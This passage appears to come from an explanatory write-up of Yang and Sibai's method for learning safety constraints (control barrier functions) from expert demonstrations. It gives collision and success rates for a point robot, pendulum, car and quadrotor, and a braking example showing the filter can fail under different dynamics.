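2. Train B on these labels, with a further term that favours satisfying the condition above.
3. Simulate the controller with the filter, and raise the constraint's value where it goes and lower it where the expert goes.

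The filter replaces the forward step, so the method doesn't have to train a policy by reinforcement learning in every round, but it needs the system's equations of motion to calculate dB/dt.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and, in brackets, the percentage that reached the goal. The comparison methods are ROCBF, which treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and the same network trained with true labels.

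| System | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 (9.8) | 0.0 (80.6) | 0.0 (86.2) |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 (95.0) | 0.2 (99.8) | 0.6 (99.4) |
| Car | 69.3 (6.4) | 1.8 (97.6) | 0.3 (99.6) |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 (0.0) | 17.1 (77.2) | 1.5 (98.0) |

The learned labels were almost as good as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but on the quadrotor they led to over ten times as many collisions. Part of this was due to a shortcut Yang and Sibai took during training. They replaced the filter with a search over a coarse grid of actions and trained B only in the last round. Without the shortcut, collisions on the quadrotor fell to 9.3 per cent and success rose to 87.6 per cent. The results also depend on the threshold at which the learned constraint counts a state as unsafe, which they chose separately for each system.

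For the point robot, the learned constraint also forbade areas far from the obstacle, because the expert's runs were mostly near the obstacle. A filter built on this constraint could interfere with a new task in those areas.

Yang and Sibai tested each filter on the system that supplied the demonstrations. With other dynamics, a filter can fail in a way that retraining a policy avoids, because the filter's check covers only the current moment. In the braking example, the learned safe set corresponds to B = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, B is zero. Full braking keeps it at zero for the original car, but for the car with weaker brakes, B falls by 4 metres per second even with the brakes fully applied. No action then satisfies the filter's condition, and the car can no longer stop in time.
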